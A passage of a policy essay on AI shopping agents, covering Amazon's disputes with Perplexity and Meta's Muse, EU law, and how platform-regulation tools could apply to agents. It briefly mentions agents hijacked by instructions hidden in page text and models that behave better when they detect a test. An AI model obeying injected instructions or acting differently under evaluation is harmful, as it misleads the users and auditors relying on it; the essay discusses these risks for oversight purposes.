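An AI agent makes it less clear whom Amazon should bring such a claim against, because the customer accepted Amazon's terms and the agent's provider may not have. In comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman raises the problem that if the user is the one who enters the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules. Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer over a small purchase, but it could close the account. It might also accuse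 Perplexity of encouraging customers to break their contracts, which would again make the dispute one between the two companies.

Another possible claim is trespass to chattels, which protects movable property, including computers, from interference. In eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000), a federal court used it to stop a price comparison service that was sending eBay about 100,000 requests a day. California's Supreme Court set a stricter test in Intel v. Hamidi (2003), requiring damage to a computer or interference with how it worked. Unwanted visits alone would not meet that test, so Amazon would need evidence that Comet damages its servers or interferes with how they work.

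### Muse runs on Meta's computers

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse AI assistant on the evening of 20 September 2026. Bishop (2026) first reported the block in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, and Constantin reports that Amazon confirmed it to Bloomberg. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. People who sent the agent to Amazon saw a message saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions they had accepted. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

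Amazon did not need a court's permission to block Muse. The Ninth Circuit decided that the hacking law was unlikely to help Amazon against Perplexity, but it did not decide that Amazon must let AI agents in. A site operator can still use technical barriers. The August ruling mostly affects what the operator can do about a provider that gets around them.

Meta would be in a weaker position than Perplexity if Amazon sued it under the hacking law. Because Muse runs in Meta's cloud, a computer that Meta owns sends the requests to Amazon. Cooley warns that agents which don't use the customer's computer as a relay "will pose greater risk" for their developers. Muse can also work while its user is asleep, whereas the court stressed that Perplexity's Assistant relied on the user's direction. Since Amazon has refused access and put up a barrier, Meta could hardly claim it thought it was allowed in.

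Meta's best reply might be that each customer controls their own virtual machine, much as they would control a laptop. Goldman mentions the Cablevision case, in which customers remotely operated a video recorder on a cable company's equipment. An appeals court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. But in American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo (2014), the Supreme Court held that a company that let customers watch television over the internet was itself performing the programmes, even though it gave each customer a separate small antenna. Both were copyright cases, so neither settles who "accesses" a shop.

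Miller (2026) suggests in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules for AI agents* that developers now have a strong incentive to build agents that work through users' own browsers and devices. It would be strange to choose this design only for legal reasons, because the same agent could make the same clicks from a laptop or a data centre, and the laptop may well be less secure. Under a 1980s statute, where the browser runs helps determine who entered the site, but it has little bearing on whether the visit harms anyone.

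### Why a site operator might refuse

Security is probably the best reason for a website to refuse a user's agent. Attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the text it reads, and Amazon's pages are full of text from outside sellers and reviewers. If a hijacked agent buys things or reveals an address, the customer will complain to Amazon as well as to the agent's provider.

Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they go into secure storage that Muse can use without seeing what is in it. Both accounts could be true. Amazon may object to Meta holding the passwords at all, however well it protects them.

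The judges accepted that the Assistant might introduce some security risk but found Amazon's evidence limited. Amazon's expert described several risks from Comet, but only one example involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity argued that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that the company had since dealt with them.

The court's discussion of harm does not cover the related problem of fraud. Shops look for signs of stolen accounts, such as a login from an unfamiliar computer followed by a quick purchase, and a cloud agent acting for an honest customer produces the same signs. If a shop relaxes its checks for agents, thieves can get through by pretending to be agents, but keeping the checks will lock some customers out of their own accounts.

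Server load could also become a problem. If one in ten of Muse's 11 million users in the US and Canada asked it to watch a price, and it checked every ten minutes for each of them, it would make about 158 million checks a day.

1,100,000 users × 144 checks a day = 158.4 million requests a day

Amazon can presumably cope with that, but a small airline might not be able to. One check an hour would reduce the total to 26.4 million, and most users would hardly notice. So the numbers are a much better argument for limiting how often agents check than for banning them.

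People may also blame sites for an agent's bad purchases. The Lisbon user would probably call the airline first. Amazon argued that the Assistant "may not select the best price, delivery method, or product recommendations". The court called this evidence of lost goodwill weak, partly because it wasn't clear how far people would blame the Assistant they had chosen to use. The cost of returns is easier to measure, since a shop that accepts them pays to handle the agent's mistakes.

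Advertising gives websites another reason to refuse agents. Amazon reported about $56 billion of advertising revenue for 2024, and much of it depends on shoppers seeing sponsored products. Agents receive these listings too, but Allouah and colleagues found that a "sponsored" label made AI models slightly less likely to choose a product. A free service that depends on adverts, such as a newspaper, might have to charge its readers if most of its visitors were software. This is a real cost to the site, but a poor reason to stop customers from ignoring adverts, which people have always been free to do.

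Amazon's spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement before they take orders for it. The comparison is strongest if Meta earns a commission on each sale, because it would then be building a business on other companies' shops. It is weaker for an agent that a customer pays to run errands, because restaurants don't usually ask who sent the person collecting the food.

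### What users and rivals would lose

EFF gives the example of a shopper who asks Comet to find the best price for 24 rolls of toilet paper and order them. A person could do this by opening several websites, but few would bother for toilet paper. The agent saves shoppers money by making comparison easy enough to do for small purchases, and that saving disappears if the largest shop can opt out.

Agents might also help people avoid manipulative design. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle the FTC's claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. An agent can click through four pages of offers to reach a cancellation button without getting tired. But shops can steer agents too, as the experiments with labels and page positions showed, so people who use agents may still be manipulated in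 a different way.

Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents out, because it launched its own agentic products in 2025. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote these tools and "bombard" shoppers with adverts (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The judges thought an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and needlessly limit a young technology, but they did not rule on Amazon's motives.

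The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supported Perplexity in court, thinks a ruling for Perplexity would also benefit journalists and researchers who use automated tools to study platforms. A broad hacking law could make that work risky whenever a platform disliked the results.

The providers are also pursuing their own interests, not just the customer's. Perplexity and Meta would like people to start shopping with an AI agent instead of at Amazon, and whoever controls that first step can later charge sellers for a place in it. Amazon protects its power over its customers by refusing the agents, and could lose some of that power to Meta if it admits them.

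### Delegation, transparency and proportionate restriction

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes three principles: delegation, transparency and proportionate restriction. They are easiest to understand when applied to the two Amazon disputes.

If customers may search a website for a kettle and buy it themselves, the website should need a good reason to stop them from delegating this to software. The agent wouldn't gain any powers that the customer lacks. For example, an ordinary passenger can't reserve 400 seats for an hour to see whether the price falls, so the passenger's agent couldn't either.

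Transparency favours Amazon, because it would count against an agent that passes itself off as an ordinary human visitor. To be transparent, Perplexity would have had to reveal when the Assistant was active. A provider can identify its agent to a website by signing the agent's requests.

Perplexity had an obvious reason not to identify its agent, however, because Amazon would have used the label to block it. More generally, developers have little incentive to label their agents if sites will refuse them for it. Proportionate restriction could solve this problem by allowing site operators to limit agents only as far as a real risk requires. Operators would give up the power to exclude all agents without a reason, which would be unattractive to them unless they learned in return which visitors were agents.

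American law doesn't impose this bargain. Senator Warner's bill would come close by requiring the largest platforms to offer an interface to registered agents. A small shop probably shouldn't have the same duty. Its customers can easily go elsewhere, and it may not have anyone on staff who could tell a dangerous agent from a harmless one.

### What EU law gives an AI agent

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 puts extra duties on very large platforms that it calls gatekeepers, and Amazon is one because of its marketplace. Several of these duties concern interoperability, the ability of different companies' products to work together, but they do not give AI agents a right to shop.

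| Duty in the Digital Markets Act | What it gives an agent | What it doesn't give |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(7): open an operating system or virtual assistant to others on the same terms as the gatekeeper's own services | Access to functions of a phone, such as those a built-in assistant uses | Entry to a shop or a travel site |
| Article 6(9): let users, and third parties they authorise, obtain the users' data continuously | The user's order history on Amazon | The power to place an order |
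| Article 7: let rival messaging services exchange messages with the gatekeeper's | Little, unless its provider also runs a messaging service | Access to the user's existing account |

In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to spell out how Google must give rival AI services the same access to Android functions that its own assistant, Gemini, has. This could help an agent work on a phone. The agent would still need the cooperation of the shops and airlines whose websites it visits, most of which aren't gatekeepers.

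Article 6(7) contains a useful model for refusals. A gatekeeper may protect the integrity of its system, but only through measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and that it can justify. This is close to the principle of proportionate restriction, and it puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to refuse.

General competition law might go further in some cases. Google had kept an app for charging electric cars out of Android Auto, its system for car screens. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company may break the law by refusing to connect an app to a platform it has opened to outside developers, even if the app can survive without it. The company can justify a refusal if connecting the app would endanger security or be technically impossible. To use this ruling against Amazon, an agent's provider would have to prove that Amazon is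 dominant and persuade a court that a shop open to human customers resembles a platform open to other companies' software. That resemblance is far from obvious.

The French competition authority considered AI agents in its Opinion 26-A-05 (2026). The opinion can influence later cases and legislation, but it is advisory and can't require a shop to admit an agent.

Meta may end up on both sides of this argument. In December 2025 the Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's policy on other AI providers' access to WhatsApp. A principle that gave Muse access to Amazon would be awkward for Meta if it also gave Muse's competitors access to WhatsApp.

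### Evidence that would justify a refusal

A site operator that had to justify refusing a user's agent would need to do more than list what might go wrong. It could compare agents' visits with human visits and check whether a narrower restriction would be enough.

| Reason | Evidence that would support a refusal | A smaller restriction to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Attackers have taken over this agent, or its provider stores passwords unsafely | A limited login that doesn't reveal the password |
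| Fraud | Customers dispute more of the agent's orders than of similar human orders | An extra check on expensive orders |
| Server load | The agent's requests slow the site or add a significant cost | A limit on requests, or a fee for heavy use |
| Bad purchases | More returns and complaints than for similar human orders | A final confirmation by the user |
| Lost advertising | The site could not cover its costs | A charge for access |

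The reason in the first row could justify an immediate block, because it would be irresponsible to wait while more customers lost their accounts. The website should lift the block when the provider fixes the fault. The other reasons are rarely as urgent, and lost advertising would more often justify charging for access than banning the agent.

Amazon can't collect most of this evidence while it can't tell agents from human customers. It would have to guess which returns came from Muse, and its figures would miss the best-disguised agents. Courts and regulators therefore have reason to be less sympathetic to a provider that conceals its agent and then complains that the site has no proof of harm.

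How a site operator treats its own AI agent would also be useful evidence. If Amazon's agent could buy a £400 laptop without an extra check, Amazon would have to explain why the same order is more dangerous when it comes from Meta's agent, Muse. Amazon might have a good answer, since it can inspect its own agent's code but not Meta's, but that would be a reason to ask for an inspection before banning Muse.

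## Which lessons from platform regulation carry over

If Amazon asked to inspect Meta's agent before banning it, Amazon would in effect be asking for an audit. In 2023 the EU began requiring the largest platforms to undergo yearly audits, assess their risks and give researchers access to data. Other laws have made companies ask for consent, change their default settings or open their services to competitors. These tools have a short and often disappointing record on platforms, but some would work better on agents.

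### Asking for consent

Cookie banners are the most familiar attempt to protect people by asking for their consent first. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined the banners on 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum requirements of EU law. In an experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. So people's answers depended heavily on the banner's layout, which the website chooses.

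The right to a feed without profiling has had similar trouble. People vs Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender Systems Turned Off* reports the main result of a 2024 YouGov survey, but turning profiling off can be difficult. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, has complained that YouTube users must go through several layers of settings to do so, and then find a blank screen and a deleted watch history. On X, where switching to a chronological feed takes one tap, about a quarter of the people in the feed experiment had already switched. They were paid volunteers, so the share among ordinary users may differ.

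According to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026), the Dutch court in Bits of Freedom v. Meta found that making users choose again every time they opened the app causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

An agent's closest equivalent to a cookie banner is a first-day screen requesting permission to "buy travel". The provider designs the screen, and the user sees it weeks before the Lisbon trip, without knowing that the answer will later cover a non-refundable £410 ticket. Asking again before every small action leads to approval fatigue. General consent is therefore a poor basis for letting an agent spend money. The Dutch court's reasoning is still useful, because it would stop a provider from resetting a user's £250 limit with each app update.

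### Explanations and risk assessments

Platforms often tell people why they are seeing a post, but the explanation may be false. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research on TikTok accounts that had never commented. For 34% of the videos these accounts saw, TikTok's explanation was "You commented on similar videos".

An agent could be wrong in the same way when it says it picked a later flight because the user dislikes early mornings. The user could at least compare that explanation with past bookings. A rule on explanations should therefore require the provider to link each stated reason to the email, instruction or purchase it came from.

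Risk assessments are meant for regulators and the public. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviewed the reports that eight platforms published between August 2024 and January 2025. Regulators had given no guidance on method, so each company used its own, and only Meta's Facebook and Instagram shared one. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, add that in these reports the platforms blame users' behaviour for risks far more readily than they blame their own design.

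The online shop Temu provides the clearest example of a bad assessment. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. The Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had parts a child could choke on.

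A platform can also list a risk in every report without reducing it. On 3 December 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) described scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram as a risk that had "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest this preliminary finding.

Assessments of agents could be much more specific, because a provider can count purchases above the user's limit, bookings that users cancelled within a day, and refund requests. Regulators would have to define these figures. Otherwise one provider would count the £410 ticket as an error because of the price, and another would leave out a £240 ticket for the wrong week.

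### Audits that check the paperwork

Solarova and colleagues read the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors, EY and KPMG, followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing. They inspected documents, interviewed managers and watched procedures at a particular moment. This method suits a company's accounts, which stay fairly stable between checks, better than a recommender system that keeps learning.

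The quality of the evidence varied a lot. To check whether users could change their recommendations, YouTube's auditors compared results before and after a settings change, but they didn't report how large the effect was. Meta's auditors confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach. TikTok's auditors said they "could not obtain sufficient evidence" about all the changes to its system during the year. TikTok got a negative conclusion on this point and the others got positive ones, so its auditors' candour may have counted against it.

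The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and confidential annexes may contain better tests. Later audits may also have improved. But companies still choose their auditors, and Bekavac and Palmieri report that X changed auditors after a critical report.

Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users and observe what the algorithm shows them. The equivalent for an agent is a test purchase. An auditor could set up 300 accounts with realistic calendars and emails, include an old date for a Lisbon trip in some of them, and ask the agent for a return flight under £250. Most of the tests could stop at the payment page, so they would cost very little.

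A rule from statistics helps to interpret a clean result. If none of the tests produces an error, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below this figure:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

If an agent makes no errors in 300 tests, that only rules out an error rate above 1%. If a million users each booked a flight, the agent could still buy 10,000 wrong tickets. Ruling out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 tests, which is feasible for software but not for people filling in forms. The result would apply only to the kinds of request tested, and only until the next major update. The auditor would also have to make the test accounts look ordinary, since some models behave better when they detect a test.

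The Commission has already used a simple version of this method in the Temu case. A regulator could start making test purchases through agents without waiting for new auditing standards, and could choose the testers itself.

### What researchers can get

The EU passed the Digital Services Act in 2022, but the detailed rules for giving researchers access to platforms' internal data came only in July 2025 (European Commission, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). By 19 May 2026, national regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

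Public data is easier to get but often incomplete. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) used fake accounts to record more than 4,000 posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended during the 2024 US and 2025 German election campaigns. They then tried to retrieve the same posts through the platforms' official research tools.

On Instagram, nearly half of the posts were unavailable because the accounts behind them had too few followers. TikTok's tool supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that a browser receives with each video. The missing items included moderation labels and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach, which researchers would need most to study the platform's own conduct. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts.

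Getting permission can be difficult too. Bekavac and Mayer describe earlier reports of unexplained refusals and delays of weeks or months. Some platforms wanted to see researchers' drafts before publication.

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for barriers to researchers. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains that platforms may not use high prices to restrict research, or contracts to ban researchers from collecting public data automatically. X had argued that some of the data was confidential, although it sold equivalent access for $5,000 a month. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the problems, after a board of national regulators had called the plan "overall inadequate".

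Public data reveals little about agents, but researchers can study an agent without the provider's database by giving it access to their own accounts and recording everything it does, much as Bekavac and Mayer did with their fake users. They most need legal protection if the provider's terms forbid such tests. Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, notes that researchers first asked for such "safe harbors" for studies of social media and now want them for generative AI too.

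Tests can't show how often real users lose money, so researchers would also need some totals from providers, such as how many Lisbon bookings users cancelled.

### How long a fine takes

In *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, Jahangir (2026) counted three fines under the Digital Services Act by 20 July 2026. The table compares them with the case about scam adverts, which had no final decision by early December.

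| Company | Subject | Case opened | Latest result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Misleading blue ticks, records of adverts, researcher access | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 months |
| Temu | Illegal products | October 2024 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 months |
| AliExpress | Illegal products | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta | Scam adverts | April 2024 | Preliminary finding, December 2026 | 31 months so far |

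A fine doesn't end a case. X has until about January 2027 to carry out its plan on adverts and researchers, three years after the Commission began investigating. AliExpress plans to appeal its fine (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*).

Negotiating changes with a platform can also be slow. In October 2025 the European Commission criticised how Facebook and Instagram handled complaints and reports of illegal content. It made Meta's promised changes binding 13 months later and gave the company another four months to introduce them (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

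The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, but actual fines have been much smaller. The record fine, against AliExpress, was about $629 million. Chapman (2026), in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, puts Meta's revenue at $650 million a day. Chapman argues that technology companies have paid penalties for a decade without fundamentally changing their business, and that regulators should specify design changes and check that they work.

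Cases this slow would be a serious problem for agents. Muse gained 11 million users in two months, and a provider might replace the underlying model several times during a 19-month investigation. Temu has already objected that the decision against it concerned an assessment from 2024 and "does not reflect the current state of our systems" (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

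The Lisbon user would also get nothing from a fine, because the money goes into the EU's budget. A regulator of agents should therefore be able to order refunds as well as fines. It should also be able to quickly suspend a single function, such as non-refundable purchases, and leave the rest of the agent running during the investigation.

### Changing the default

Most people leave settings as they find them, so a safer default can help users who would never change the settings themselves. Rules for minors have tested this idea most. In 2021, when companies had to start complying with the UK's children's code, Instagram made new accounts for under-16s private by default and YouTube turned off autoplay for teenagers. The companies also had other reasons to make these changes, including pressure from American politicians.

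A weak default achieves very little. TikTok set a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, who could continue by entering a passcode. Internal documents reported by NPR in 2024 showed that the limit reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Protections for minors also depend on knowing who is a minor. The Digital Services Act bans adverts based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is under 18, but Solarova and colleagues found that Meta's auditors simply relied on users' stated ages.

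The Commission has begun to challenge the design of feeds more directly. In July 2026 it reached preliminary findings against addictive features on Facebook and Instagram and against TikTok's settings for minors' accounts. In November it objected to TikTok's main feed, which recommends more and more videos on a subject such as sadness or body image to people if they watch such videos. These findings aren't final, so it's too early to know whether new designs will improve users' health.

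*Better Feeds*, a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that feeds serve users' long-term interests by default. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes the institute's model law, which would give minors a feed without profiling and require platforms to take "all reasonable steps" to follow users' stated preferences. It also describes a Facebook user with health anxiety who kept seeing distressing medical content after asking for less of it more than 100 times. It is much easier to check whether an AI agent kept to a £250 spending limit than whether a feed followed a request for "less of this".

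The model law also includes public holdout tests, in which a platform would leave a small random group on the old version of its feed and compare the results. These tests would suit agents well. Suppose a provider updates its agent for a million users but leaves 10,000 on the old version. If 50 of those 10,000 ask for refunds, compared with 80 of every 10,000 updated users, the update has probably made the agent worse. Security fixes would have to go to everyone immediately, but most other updates could reach the last 1% of users a few weeks later.

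For the Lisbon flight, the defaults would be an approval step before any non-refundable purchase and a spending limit that the payment server enforces. Regulators could require both now. The lesson from TikTok's passcode is that a user shouldn't be able to remove the limit with one tap during a purchase.

### Leaving one provider for another

Some laws give people a right to take their data to a competitor (portability) or to use one service with another (interoperability). Such rights have sometimes had little effect. The EU has required WhatsApp to let rival messaging services connect since March 2024, but Meta didn't announce the first two partners, the little-known BirdyChat and Haiket, until November 2025. Signal and Threema had said they didn't want to connect, partly because they might not be able to protect their users' privacy.

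Szymielewicz wants the EU to extend the messaging rule to social networks, so that people could keep their Facebook contacts and have an independent company rank their posts. The social network Bluesky already lets users choose between ranking systems made by different people. But competitors can't rely on access that a platform is free to withdraw. Independent apps for Twitter and Reddit were popular, but in 2023 Twitter banned them and Reddit raised its charges so much that several closed.

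Open banking has been more successful. In 2017 the UK's competition regulator ordered the nine largest banks to let authorised companies see customers' accounts and start payments, if the customer agreed. By mid-2025 the system had about 15 million users. It had a common technical standard and a supervised list of companies. It also had an obvious use, which the WhatsApp rule arguably lacks.

A similar system for agents would let users take preferences such as "one bag" and "no flights before eight" to a new provider. Passwords and permissions should not transfer. The new agent should ask the airline and the payment company for new permission, and the old agent's access should end the same day. Otherwise, a user who switched providers because of the £410 ticket might have two agents that could buy tickets.

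### Too late, or aimed at the wrong harm

Facebook opened in 2004, and the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in 2025. By then platforms had built their businesses around advertising and long visits, and they spent heavily to resist any rule that threatened either. Appel sees a similar pattern in generative AI, where investment is high and regulation lags behind, but argues that governments can avoid old mistakes by learning from social media, since the two differ mostly in degree.

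But early rules can miss their target. The US Congress passed the Communications Decency Act in 1996 mainly to protect children from indecent material. The Supreme Court struck down that part a year later, but Section 230 survived and has shaped the law on feeds that nobody had in mind at the time. Similarly, the EU's cookie rule covered information stored on people's devices, and companies developed other ways to track them.

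Appel's recommendations concentrate on content, including political bias and election integrity, because chatbots mostly produced text and images in 2024. A law based on them might have improved what chatbots say about politicians without affecting how AI agents buy plane tickets for people.

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge observed that while a technology is new, it's easy to change but hard to know what needs changing. By the time its harms are clear, people and businesses depend on it.

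The best approach is to start with rules that are useful whichever harm turns out to matter most. Action logs, spending limits, refunds and incident reports help with expensive flights, hidden commissions and hijacked agents, and a legislature could repeal them without much disruption. Starting early also matters because nobody can later create records for years when the law didn't require them. Detailed lists of forbidden uses can wait for better evidence, except where the danger is already obvious.

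Starting early also has a political advantage. Few providers depend on commissions on agents' purchases yet, so a rule against hidden commissions would threaten less revenue now than in five years.

### What platforms never had to do

An agent's records make some regulatory tools stronger, since a regulator can use them to count wrong purchases and return the money. They also make data access riskier, since a burglar could, for example, learn from a leaked action log when the agent's user will be away.

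Agents also hold passwords and permissions, and can keep using them after the user closes the app. A regulator that suspended an agent would need to cut off its access to accounts without harming the users who rely on it. If the Lisbon user had paid a deposit on a flat and the agent was due to pay the rest on Friday, a sudden shutdown could make them lose the booking. This problem hardly arises when a regulator orders changes to a feed. The provider should have to hand unfinished tasks back to users with a list of deadlines.

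Agents also make binding agreements for their users with other parties, such as the airline in the Lisbon example. Airlines could be among the first to notice a fault, for instance if 300 customers who used the same agent asked to change their flights in the same week. The Digital Services Act gives priority to reports of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", organisations with proven expertise. Airlines, banks and large shops could play a similar role by reporting agents' mistakes, though a regulator would have to watch for companies that exaggerated the problems of a rival's agent.

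The table applies each tool to the purchase of the Lisbon ticket.

| Tool | Verdict for agents | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| General consent at sign-up | Unsuitable | Permission to "buy travel" doesn't show that the user wanted this ticket |
| Explanations of choices | Usable if changed | Each reason must point to the email or instruction behind it |
| Risk assessments | Usable if changed | Providers must report wrong bookings and refunds by a common definition |
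| Test purchases by a regulator | Usable as it stands | The Commission has already bought products from Temu in this way |
| Yearly outside audits | Usable if changed | Auditors must test the agent's behaviour, and repeat the tests after major updates |
| Researchers' access to public data | Unsuitable | Bookings and emails are private |
| Researchers' access to internal data | Usable if changed | Totals are usually enough, with legal protection for independent tests |
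| Fines | Usable if changed | Regulators also need quick suspensions and the power to order refunds |
| Safer defaults | Usable as it stands | The agent asks before a non-refundable purchase, and a server enforces the limit |
| Portability | Usable if changed | Preferences move to the new provider, and the old agent's permissions end |
| Interoperability | Usable if changed | Agents must be able to place orders, under supervision like that of open banking |
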